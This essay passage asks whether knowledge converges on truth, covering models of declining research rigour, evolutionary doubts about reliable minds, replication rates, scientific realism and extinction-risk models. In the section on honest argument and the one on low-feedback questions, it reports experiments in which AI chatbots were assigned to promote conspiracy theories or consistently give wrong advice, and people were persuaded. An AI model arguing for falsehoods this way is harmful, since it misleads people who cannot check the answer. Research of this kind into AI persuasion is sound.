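The laboratories start with an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Careful work is slow, so a laboratory at that level starts a study in only about 63% of periods, while one with an effort of 1 does so in every period. Journals publish new findings only when they are positive. In each period an old laboratory closes, and a new one inherits the methods of a laboratory that its publications have made successful, with occasional small random changes.

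From these assumptions we can work out what a careful and a careless laboratory would publish in 100 periods:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 63 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 3 | 60 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the careful one, so its methods spread. In the simulations, effort fell until most published findings were false. Nobody had to cheat or even notice what was happening. The careless laboratory also publishes more true findings than the careful one, but readers can't tell which findings are true.

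Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still declined, even when half of all studies were replications, because some careless laboratories escaped detection and other laboratories copied them.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, when laboratories can choose how often to replicate, replication becomes so attractive that for a time it makes up almost all research. But laboratories do it carelessly, and they eventually return to careless new work. The original conclusion therefore stands. Correcting the mistake took seven years and required someone willing to do the kind of repetitive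 work that the model predicts science will undervalue.

Real evidence fits the model in at least one respect. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of social and behavioural science research, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and that chance did not improve over the period, although methodologists had been complaining about it since 1962.

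Other models show that the decline depends on what institutions reward. If journals published negative results and employers valued them as much as positive ones, the careless laboratory's advantage in the worked example would shrink from nearly 9:1 to 1.6:1, with the remainder due to its faster work. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, found that false discoveries fell most when funders also chose at random among proposals that met a standard of rigour. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, found that high effort can return without any replication if scientists have theories that help them choose more promising hypotheses. These results count strongly against the idea that science must decay, but they do not make reform certain, since the people with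 the power to change the rewards have often done well under them.

### Whether evolved minds can find the truth

In all these mechanisms, individual minds still work properly. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in the 1990s that, without God, we would have no reason to trust even our own minds. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps animals survive and reproduce, and beliefs affect survival only through behaviour. False beliefs can produce the right behaviour if they come with suitable desires. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who wants to pet a tiger but thinks the best way to do so is to run away from it. Paul survives as well as someone afraid of tigers. Plantinga concludes that if unguided evolution produced our minds, the chance that they are reliable is low or unknown, and that anyone who accepts this has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including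 their belief in unguided evolution.

Plantinga, a Christian, uses this as an argument against naturalism and does not think our minds are unreliable. But someone who accepts naturalism could take it as an argument for the deep version of the madness objection.

In one version, Plantinga supposes that a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true. The chance that at least three quarters of them are true is then less than 1 in 10^58. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Beliefs that share a source tend to be true or false together, as when good eyesight produces thousands of true beliefs or a misleading witness makes a whole jury wrong. The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober added in 1998 that natural selection can act only on variations that arise. Paul's pair of errors saves him from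 tigers, but he would need other lucky pairs for snakes, cliffs and poisonous berries, and it is hard to see how a brain that supplied them all would have evolved.

Plantinga has a better example, a tribe who think that everything is a witch. They believe that this tree-witch bears good fruit and that tiger-witch is dangerous. Strictly speaking, nearly all their beliefs are false, yet they behave sensibly. This does show that selection tolerates some widespread errors. But the tribe still know where the fruit is, because their mistake is about what things ultimately are, which makes no difference to finding food.

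The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman used mathematical models and simulated evolution to reach a similar conclusion about perception, which he summarizes as "fitness beats truth". Suppose, for example, that an animal can survive only in a territory with between 25 and 75 units of water. All amounts from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and the animal sees only two colours. If it sees red when there are fewer than 50 units and green when there are more, the colours accurately reflect the quantity but are useless, because half the territories of each colour are deadly. If instead it sees green for safe and red for deadly, and can choose between two territories, it will find a safe one 75% of the time instead of 50%. Hoffman infers that the objects we see are like icons on a computer screen, which are useful but do not resemble what lies behind them.

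The result depends on the animal having only one goal. If it also needs to nest somewhere with fewer than 50 units of water, its colours for safe and deadly don't help it choose a site, but four colours showing the quantity in order would help with both tasks. Marlene Berke and colleagues reported in 2022 that when simulated animals had many changing goals but a fixed way of seeing, selection favoured accurate perception. The philosopher Manolo Martínez had published other counterexamples in 2019. In any case, an animal that sees green for "safe" is also perceiving a kind of truth, about how well the territory suits it.

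Humans have more varied goals than almost any other animal, and we can use instruments to check what we see. The evolutionary arguments therefore give us little reason to distrust ordinary perception. They give us more reason to distrust our intuitions about matters that never affected our ancestors' survival, such as the origin of the universe or the behaviour of very small particles. Physicists rely on experiments to study these matters.

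### Whether honest argument has an edge

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies to pessimism about public reasoning in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls violence and emotional rhetoric symmetric weapons, because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. He calls honest argument an asymmetric weapon because, when people do it properly, it favours whoever is right. Argument is slow and converts few people at a time, but he thinks its small advantage should accumulate in the long run, since with any other method the side that is right wins only by luck.

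But repetition helps whichever side is more likely to win each debate, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If the true side has a 51% chance of winning each debate, it has about a 98% chance of winning most of 10,001 debates. If it has only a 49% chance of winning each one, the false side has about a 98% chance of winning most of them.

Some kinds of debate clearly favor things other than truth, such as a loud voice or a large advertising budget. Even accurate evidence can mislead if someone selects it for that purpose. Alexander notes that tobacco companies paid for sound research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking.

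Alexander raised a deeper doubt in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). He still thought that unlimited evidence, intelligence and time might lead to the truth, but noted that progress towards it need not be steady. If the arguments for the wrong answer are easy to understand and those for the right answer are difficult, studying a question can make people more wrong until they have studied it a great deal. He called such questions epistemic traps, and worried that nobody might yet have studied some of them enough to reach the point where more study helps.

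Alexander's main example is Britain around 1900, where he says more educated people were more likely to favour socialism. The best economic arguments against central planning came decades later. Many less educated people opposed it out of loyalty to king, country or religion, and Alexander thinks they were right. Even if we accept his history and his politics, people escaped this epistemic trap partly because other countries tried central planning and millions died in the resulting famines. Some mistakes may leave no survivors to learn from them.

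Recent experiments with chatbots have tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with an AI system that argued either for or against it. In the first study, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale when the system argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly in statistical terms, though about nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

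Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When the researchers told participants that the system had misled them, and the system corrected its false claims, belief dropped below its starting level. In another study, they instructed the system to use only accurate arguments. It debunked conspiracy theories about as well as before, but its effect when promoting them fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. Honest argument does favour the truth, as Alexander says, but the advantage comes largely from the rule of honesty, which somebody has to enforce. Mostly accurate claims could still make people believe something false, as the tobacco companies' research did.

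### Falling bridges and self-defeating doubt

Some rules need no one to enforce them, because breaking them has physical consequences that prestige and clever argument can't prevent. In December 1879 the railway bridge over the Tay in Scotland collapsed in a storm, killing everyone on the train crossing it. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. Engineers designed the nearby Forth Bridge to withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, and it is still standing.

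This reply is strong where failure is quick and obvious and its cause is easy to trace. It also explains why the surgeon in Caplan's example is sane at work but foolish when voting. But practice tests only what people actually do, so a bridge designed using a mistaken theory of materials can stand for a century if its builders used twice as much steel as they needed.

Alexander makes a different reply to those who think that people are immune to facts. He argues that anyone who believes this about everybody should stop trusting their own opinions, including that one, and that anyone who believes it about half the population should wonder how they know they are in the other half. He notes that a well-known study found that correcting people's mistakes made them believe those mistakes more firmly. Another team found the opposite, and the two teams then ran a larger study together, which found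 that corrections usually do not backfire. The evidence that people are widely immune to facts was partly wrong, and the scientists involved changed their minds when they saw better evidence.

If all human reasoning is worthless, so is any reasoning that leads to this conclusion. So nobody can have good grounds for believing that we are totally mad, but that doesn't make the claim false. People are sometimes unconscious, even though nobody can truthfully say "I am unconscious". This self-defeat reply shows only that we can't consistently argue that our minds are hopeless. To show that the truth will win with probability one, we would need to show that our minds are good enough.

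The reply also does not answer more limited doubts. We can use a reliable method to expose an unreliable one without contradicting ourselves, as when we measure the lines in an optical illusion with a ruler. Caplan, Kuran, and Smaldino and McElreath likewise use surveys, historical records and mathematics to criticize particular kinds of belief, and their arguments would fail only if those tools were unreliable too.

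### Where error meets little resistance

The objection is most defensible for questions on which people get little feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions about science, logic and probability and let them discuss five of these with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up following the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. When they weren't told the answer, they followed the good adviser 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. Participants could recognize a bad adviser, but only if they could see the results of its advice. Five conversations are a short test, and over a longer period people might find other ways to check advice,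 but on many public questions they can't look up the correct answer.

Sometimes the results of a decision come too late to affect the people who made it. Cancers caused by asbestos usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure, when the managers who ignored the danger have retired. Sometimes nobody finds out whether the decision was right, because a country that chooses one policy never sees what would have happened under another. And sometimes people would rather not know. A government that punishes critics hears less about its failures, and a voter who enjoys a false belief has no reason to look for evidence against it.

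Errors of this kind do not necessarily disappear with time. In the model at the start of this section, they arise in fields where the rate of correction is low and the rewards for error persist. If researchers corrected only 0.5% of false beliefs each year, while those rewards led them to replace 2% of true beliefs with false ones, 80% of beliefs would eventually be false.

People can create feedback where none existed. Yudkowsky describes how American anaesthetists began recording what happened to their patients, adopted simple monitoring standards and, by his account, reduced deaths a hundredfold. But most other hospital departments did not publish comparable figures, and the people who could have decided to publish them were often the ones bad figures would have embarrassed.

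## What the record of science shows about convergence

Scientists get more feedback than voters or hospital managers because they design experiments to produce it. If knowledge converges on the truth anywhere, it should in science, and historians have good records of what scientists have believed over the past four centuries.

Scientific realists think the record of science shows convergence. They hold that successful theories are approximately true, even about things nobody can see, and that newer theories are usually closer to the truth than older ones. They argue that it would otherwise be a miracle that the theories work so well.

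### Successful theories that were false

The philosopher Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied that many theories have worked well and still been false. One of his examples is the caloric theory, which many leading chemists accepted in the late eighteenth century. It held that heat is a fluid, caloric, that flows from hot things to cold ones. The theory explained, among other things, how heat spreads along a metal bar. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low. He reasoned that a sound wave releases hidden caloric from the air it compresses, which warms the air and speeds up the wave. Physicists still use his formula, though they now know that heat is not a fluid.

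Another of Laudan's examples is the ether, an invisible substance that was thought to fill all space and carry light waves. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. One judge of a French prize competition thought this absurd, but another did the experiment and found the spot. Laudan remarks that if this does not count as success, nothing does. Physicists gave up the ether early in the twentieth century.

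Laudan listed a dozen such theories, and guessed that for every successful theory that was right about what exists, half a dozen successful ones were wrong. He also pointed out that a largely correct idea can fail for a long time. For decades, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's claim that continents move, and they accepted a much revised version only in the 1960s.

Other philosophers turned these cases into a prediction, the pessimistic induction. If most successful theories of the past were false, today's are probably false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that nobody has established the six-to-one ratio and that there is no agreed way to count theories. It also reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Lewis that the ratio would prove little even if it were correct. Suppose only one theory in 50 is true, all true theories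 succeed, and 5% of false ones do. Of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones will succeed, so most successful theories will be false even though 95% of false theories fail. If scientists later get better at proposing theories, so that one in five is true, 200 true theories and 40 false ones will succeed out of 1,000.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's hand-picked list with a random sample of 40 theories. About 72% were still accepted, 15% had been abandoned, and the rest were in dispute. This is better evidence than a list of failures, although a sample of theories that people still write about could easily miss forgotten ones.

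### Alternatives nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gave a different argument, based on nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. In Stanford's view, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, which the parent's body merely passes on. That idea fitted the evidence at least as well, and biologists eventually adopted a version of it.

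*Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (2021) explains that Stanford thinks history gives us a positive reason to believe that unknown rivals to our theories do exist, not just that they might. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when an equally good one had not occurred to them, so they are probably doing so now. In the terms used earlier, they are misspecified learners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes an early version of this worry from the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Light might be a stream of particles or a wave in a medium, he wrote, but "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Quantum physics now describes light as something other than these two options.

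This argument is harder to answer than Laudan's because it does not depend on a count of abandoned theories. But Darwin's cousin Francis Galton thought of a theory based on inherited material within a decade, so the alternative Darwin had failed to imagine soon occurred to someone else. Far more scientists can think of alternatives now, but their training is much more uniform than that of Victorian naturalists, which may partly cancel the advantage.

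How much Stanford's argument matters also depends on how different the unknown theories are from the accepted ones. If a new theory keeps most of the old one, people who believed the old one were not badly wrong.

### What survived the ether

The standard example of something that survived is a set of equations that Fresnel published in the 1820s for how much light a surface reflects. When light in air meets glass head-on,

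share reflected = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))²,

where n is the number of times faster light travels in air than in the glass. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so the surface reflects 4% of the light. Fresnel derived his equations from supposed vibrations of the ether. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, yet the same equations follow. They still follow now that nobody believes in the ether.

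Henri Poincaré concluded in 1900 that we can learn from theories how things are related, but not what those things are. John Worrall revived this view in 1989 under the name structural realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he saw it as a way to accept both that the success of science is no miracle and that its theories keep changing. On this view, science converges on the structure of the world even though its account of what the world is made of changes.

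Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, agrees that the equations survived but says that philosophers have badly distorted the history. Maxwell and his followers continued to believe in the ether, although the usual story says they replaced it with a free-standing field. The break in ideas therefore came later than the change of theory that is supposed to illustrate it. The equations survived that break too, so the main point still holds.

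A more serious difficulty is that knowing only the structure of the world may tell us too little. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that if we say only that some unobservable things are related in a certain pattern, almost any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit it. A structural realist therefore has to say something about which relations are the real ones, which is a step back towards ordinary realism.

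Many realists claim that the parts of a theory responsible for its success tend to survive, whether or not they are equations. Under Newton's law of gravity, the pull of other planets slowly turns Mercury's orbit by about 531 arcseconds per century. Einstein kept this explanation and accounted for the additional 43 arcseconds that Newton's theory could not explain. Stanford objects that we credit an old theory's success to the parts we still believe, so those parts are bound to match our current theory. The objection fails in this case because astronomers knew which part of Newton's theory explained the 531 arcseconds long before Einstein replaced it.

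A theory that gets only the structure of the world right is often enough for agency. A lens maker needs to know how much light the glass reflects, and Fresnel's equations give the right answer whatever light is. But the best examples of structure surviving a change of theory come from mathematical physics. In medicine, physicians for some two thousand years explained disease as an imbalance of four bodily fluids and bled patients to correct it, and hardly anything of that theory survives today.

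### Whether recent science is different

Nearly all of Laudan's examples of abandoned theories date from the nineteenth century or earlier. Fahrbach (2011) argues in *How the growth of science ends theory change* that this makes them a poor guide to the present. The numbers of scientists and journal articles have doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. He estimates that at least 95% of all scientific work has been done since 1915, and at least 80% since 1950. Scientists had already abandoned every theory on Laudan's list by 1915.

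Fahrbach thinks we should measure the stability of theories against the amount of work that has tested them rather than against time. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. By the time he wrote, scientists were publishing over 6 million articles a year, so at the old rate we should see a comparable change every two months. But he says the most successful theories, including evolution, the periodic table and the role of microbes in infectious disease, have hardly changed in 50 to 80 years.

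The philosopher Brad Wray replied in 2013 that earlier scientists could have said the same. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, the latest 60 years always contain seven eighths of all the work done so far. A physicist in 1890 could have concluded that the theories of the previous 60 years, including the ether theory, would last. Florian Müller added in 2015 that scientific work probably has diminishing returns, since basic results usually take less work than later refinements. A million articles today may therefore test a theory less severely than a million did a century ago.

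Scientists in 1890 had less reason for confidence in many of their theories than scientists have now, although Wray assumes in his reply that their reasons were as good. Fahrbach argues in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* that today's best theories have had far more predictive success than any theory that scientists later rejected. For example, every chemical reaction is a small test of the periodic table, and chemists have carried out an enormous number of reactions.

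His argument is weaker on which theories count as the best. Geologists abandoned fixed continents in the 1960s, and doctors stopped blaming most ulcers on acid alone after the 1980s, both within his stable period. He could reply that neither belief had passed nearly as many tests as the periodic table. But he admits that he has no precise measure of success, and without one he risks counting a theory among the best because it survived. He also excludes fundamental physics from his list as a special case. General relativity and quantum theory have each passed extremely demanding tests, yet physicists do not know how to combine them and expect to revise at least one.

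The number of scientists cannot keep doubling every 20 years indefinitely, since in a thousand years it would grow by a factor of about a million billion. Fahrbach gives good reasons to trust much of what scientists already believe, but no reason to expect that they will test answers to open questions at the same pace.

In his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes that a scientific claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists consider it an established fact and those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. The claims that the Sun is a star and that smoking causes cancer easily meet this standard, while current theories of what dark matter is made of do not. Vickers, who has also compiled a list of false theories that made successful predictions, argues that scientists have never had to give up a claim that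 met the standard.

The standard is sensible and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a whole theory is true. But few sciences had such large and varied communities before the twentieth century, so its good record is short. Agreement also means less if most scientists rely on the same few experts, as in an information cascade. Vickers's requirement of diversity reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

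### What happens when scientists repeat the work

Most published findings fall far short of that standard. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant result in the same direction. By this measure, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% of the papers when each paper counts once. In about 10% of the papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

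The effects were also much smaller. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 means that one thing accounts for about 6% of the variation in another, and 0.10 means about 1%. Some shrinkage was to be expected because the project repeated only positive results, which are more likely than others to have been inflated by chance. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions of success that the researchers tried.

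Tim Parker, a biologist who did not take part, told Carl Zimmer (2026) of the New York Times that the low rate matched the results of earlier, smaller studies. One of these, a 2015 project in psychology, replicated 36% of 97 positive findings.

These projects partly support both the claim that science fails and the claim that it corrects itself, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose half of all published findings are true, and a replication confirms 95% of the true ones and 2.5% of the false ones. About 49% of findings will then replicate, close to the rate that Tyner and colleagues observed, and 97% of those will be true. A reader who waits for a successful replication will therefore be right far more often than one who trusts the original paper. The 97% figure is probably too high, because an original study and its replication can share the same flaw, such as a faulty questionnaire.

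Replications are rare. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a programme of 865 researchers, who repeated work from only about 4% of the 3,900 papers in their sample. The findings they tested had been published 8 to 17 years before the results came out. Success rates did not differ significantly by year of publication, so they give no clear sign that research improved over that decade. Scientists do not always notice corrections either. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that after a well-known replication failed, only 12% of the later papers citing the original study mentioned the failure.

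Social scientists have a method that finds errors well but rarely use it, for much the same reasons that careless laboratories succeed in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Convergence is fastest for claims that many people have to rely on. Chemists, for example, need no special programme to test the periodic table, because they would soon notice in their ordinary work if it were wrong.

### Bursts of discovery that stopped

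People can also stop seeking new knowledge. In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athenians and the foreigners who came to study with them laid much of the foundation of Western philosophy and historical writing. From the late eighth century, scholars in Baghdad under the Abbasid caliphs translated Greek, Persian and Indian works into Arabic and went beyond them. Around 820, al-Khwarizmi wrote the book that gave algebra its name. In Song China (960–1279), inventors developed movable type and gunpowder weapons, and sailors began to steer by compass. In fifteenth-century Florence, Filippo Brunelleschi demonstrated linear perspective and built the cathedral's dome.

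All these bursts of discovery slowed down, and historians still argue about why. Conquest is an obvious possible cause, but it didn't always stop research. Macedonia defeated Athens in 338 BC, Mongol armies sacked Baghdad in 1258 and completed their conquest of Song China in 1279, and foreign powers fought over Italy from 1494. But Aristotle founded his school in Athens after the Macedonian victory, and a Mongol ruler paid for the great observatory at Maragha, in Persia, the year after the sack of Baghdad.

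In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the American sociologist Jack Goldstone argues that many premodern economies went through spurts in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together. Economic historians had tended to assume that these economies barely grew, except when recovering from crises. Goldstone calls the spurts "efflorescences", and his examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China. The spurts could last for generations, but they levelled off instead of feeding further growth.

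On this account, rapid progress is fairly common but rarely lasts, which counts against the idea that learning, once under way, keeps itself going. But later societies often built on earlier discoveries. Baghdad's translators worked from Greek texts, and European scholars later translated Arabic books into Latin. Knowledge as a whole therefore grew more steadily than it did in any one place, although its growth depended on another society being ready to take over.

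### Whether the modern take-off was likely or lucky

The modern period has lasted longer and spread further. In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, Goldstone (2015) sets out to explain a lasting acceleration of income per person in Britain between 1700 and 1900, driven by simultaneous innovations in energy, materials, transport and organization.

Goldstone thinks this was a sudden jump that could easily not have happened. The sociologist Joseph Bryant objected that so large a change must have needed long preparation, with older social and economic relationships gradually shifting. Goldstone answered that Bryant was assuming big changes always have big causes, and that history need not be so continuous.

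Long preparation probably made the Industrial Revolution possible, and luck probably had a good deal to do with where and when it began. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in 2000 that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England was lucky in where its coal lay. Early steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. England had many mines that needed pumping, while China's main coalfields were far from its richest region. But cheap coal would have been of little use without people who understood air pressure and could make accurate metal cylinders. Joel Mokyr traces that knowledge to a network of European scholars who exchanged letters across borders and could move to another state if their own ruler persecuted them. This network took centuries to develop.

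This dispute matters less for the inevitability claim than one might expect, because a take-off that depends on luck can still be certain to happen eventually. If each efflorescence has only a 10% chance of turning into lasting growth, the chance that at least one of 20 will do so is 88%. That chance approaches certainty if efflorescences keep coming and the odds do not worsen. The dispute over how growth began does not settle whether it will last.

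### One history, and a short one

We have only one history of science to learn from, and its parts are not independent. Laudan's dozen theories came mostly from one connected tradition, whose members read each other's books. But Babylonian and Maya astronomers, who had no contact with each other, both worked out that Venus repeats its cycle of appearances about every 584 days, which is correct to within a day. Neither had anything like the modern explanation, that Venus and the Earth both circle the Sun. This agreement fits structural realism rather well, but it is a single case and concerns an object that anyone can see in the sky.

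The period of fast growth is also short. If growth had a constant 1% chance of stopping each year, it would have only an 8% chance of lasting 250 years, so its continuation since the eighteenth century is evidence against a risk that high. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 250 years would be 78%, so we can't rule out that risk from the record. Yet at that risk, the chance of growth continuing for 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000.

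The survivorship bias that weakened Smart's case also affects this record, since only people whose civilization has survived can examine it. Some philosophers infer that our survival is no evidence about how safe we have been, because we could not have observed anything else.

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival can still be evidence. A prisoner who is alive after fifty marksmen have fired can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. But he knows that fifty trained marksmen almost never all miss by accident, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for how often growing civilizations destroy themselves.

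## Whether a growing civilization survives long enough

Nobody knows how often growing civilizations destroy themselves, but we can work out how rarely it would have to happen for the inevitability claim to be true. Every process described so far takes time. A society can relearn what it forgets, but it can't recover from extinction. Any claim about where learning leads in the long run therefore applies only to civilizations that survive long enough.

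### The survival formula

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999 and the chance of surviving two is 0.999². If it changes from year to year, we multiply the different yearly chances together. For a small hazard h, the number 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. The approximation becomes exact as we divide time into shorter and shorter steps, which gives

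chance of surviving for ever = e^(−cumulative risk),

where cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If that sum is infinite, the chance is zero.

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, the cumulative hazard after 1,000 years is 1, and the chance of survival is 1/e, or about 37%. After 10,000 years the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the hazard rate instead starts at 0.1% a year and falls smoothly, halving every century, each century adds half as much hazard as the one before. The total then never exceeds about 0.144, and the chance of surviving forever is about 87%.

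A hazard rate that approaches zero is not enough for survival. If the rate started at 0.1% and fell as 1/(1000 + t), its sum would still be infinite, as it was for the risk of losing a truth.

Even the favourable case leaves a 13% chance of extinction. A civilization is certain to survive only if it faces no risk of extinction at any time, including now, and hardly anyone believes this about a world with nuclear weapons. If extinction counts as a bad outcome, the strict inevitability claim is false for humanity. In a universe with infinitely many civilizations, it might be certain that some survive, but that would not help the others. The remaining question is whether humanity's chance of survival is high, low or zero.

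### Natural dangers

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the risk of natural extinction from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. They concluded that the yearly chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* is about ten times as old, so by the same reasoning the yearly chance is probably below 1 in 870,000.

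An estimate of extinction risk based on our own survival could have survivorship bias, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the bias probably makes little difference. Their figures also fit the extinction rates of other mammals.

If natural risks have a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the chance that they do so in the next 10,000 years is only about 1%. Over 10 million years, though, humanity's chance of surviving them would be about 1 in 100,000. A civilization that means to last forever has to reduce natural risks too, and growing knowledge clearly helps with that. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh points out that astronomers are now much better at detecting dangerous asteroids.

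The estimate leaves out every danger our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. The record since 1945 is too short to show that the risk from these newer dangers is low. If human inventions had posed a 1% risk of extinction every year since then, we would still have had about a 45% chance of surviving until now. The estimate also leaves out disasters that destroy a civilization but not the species.

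### How growth could lower the risk

Economic growth has given people new ways to destroy themselves, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower growth is usually more dangerous in the long run.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A civilization passes through each level once, and its risk there depends on the hazard rate and how long it stays. Suppose a dangerous stretch has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year. A civilization that takes 200 years to cross it has a 67% chance of surviving, and one that takes 100 years has an 82% chance. If a civilization stops advancing partway, the hazard rate stays at 0.2% and extinction is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. People might be safer for a while, but they would have to live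 through the nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

This model gives no reason to think that later levels will be safer, so they add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and let x be the fraction they do consume. Then

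hazard rate = δ × A^α × x^β,

where δ is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how strongly cutting consumption reduces it. The model assumes that β is larger than α. In the main example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if people consume everything they can. If they keep their consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to a half, and the hazard rate becomes 2 × ¼, or half what it was. People in this model can always afford more safety without becoming poorer, provided they want it enough.

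How much people want safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. The value of one more dollar is proportional to consumption to the power −γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar, and if γ is 1.5, it cuts that value by about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, under the planner's best policy, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is greater than 1, extra consumption becomes worth so little compared with staying alive that the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a level above zero, so extinction is certain in both cases.

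Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, with γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year. At first the planner gives up nothing for safety, so the hazard rate rises, reaching 0.1% a year today. It begins to fall around 2050 and in the long run halves about every 170 years. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. The chance of surviving forever, counting from today, is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose today's hazard rate to match an often-cited guess and set the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

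With the same values, extinction would be certain if technology grew by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Technology would never stop growing, but people would get richer too slowly for the hazard rate to fall fast enough.

The idea that richer people buy more safety is plausible, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes it as a standard result in economics that seems consistent with data. But economists estimate γ from how people save and work at current levels of wealth, while the theorem requires γ to stay above 1 at levels nobody has yet experienced.

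### When faster growth is fatal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster growth makes extinction certain. Dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while safety measures divide the hazard rate by (1 + t)², regardless of how fast technology grows. If k is 0.5, the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5, so the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If k is 1.5, the hazard rate falls only as 1/(1 + t)^0.5, so the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. People in the second case would still see the hazard rate fall every year and might reasonably expect to reach safety.

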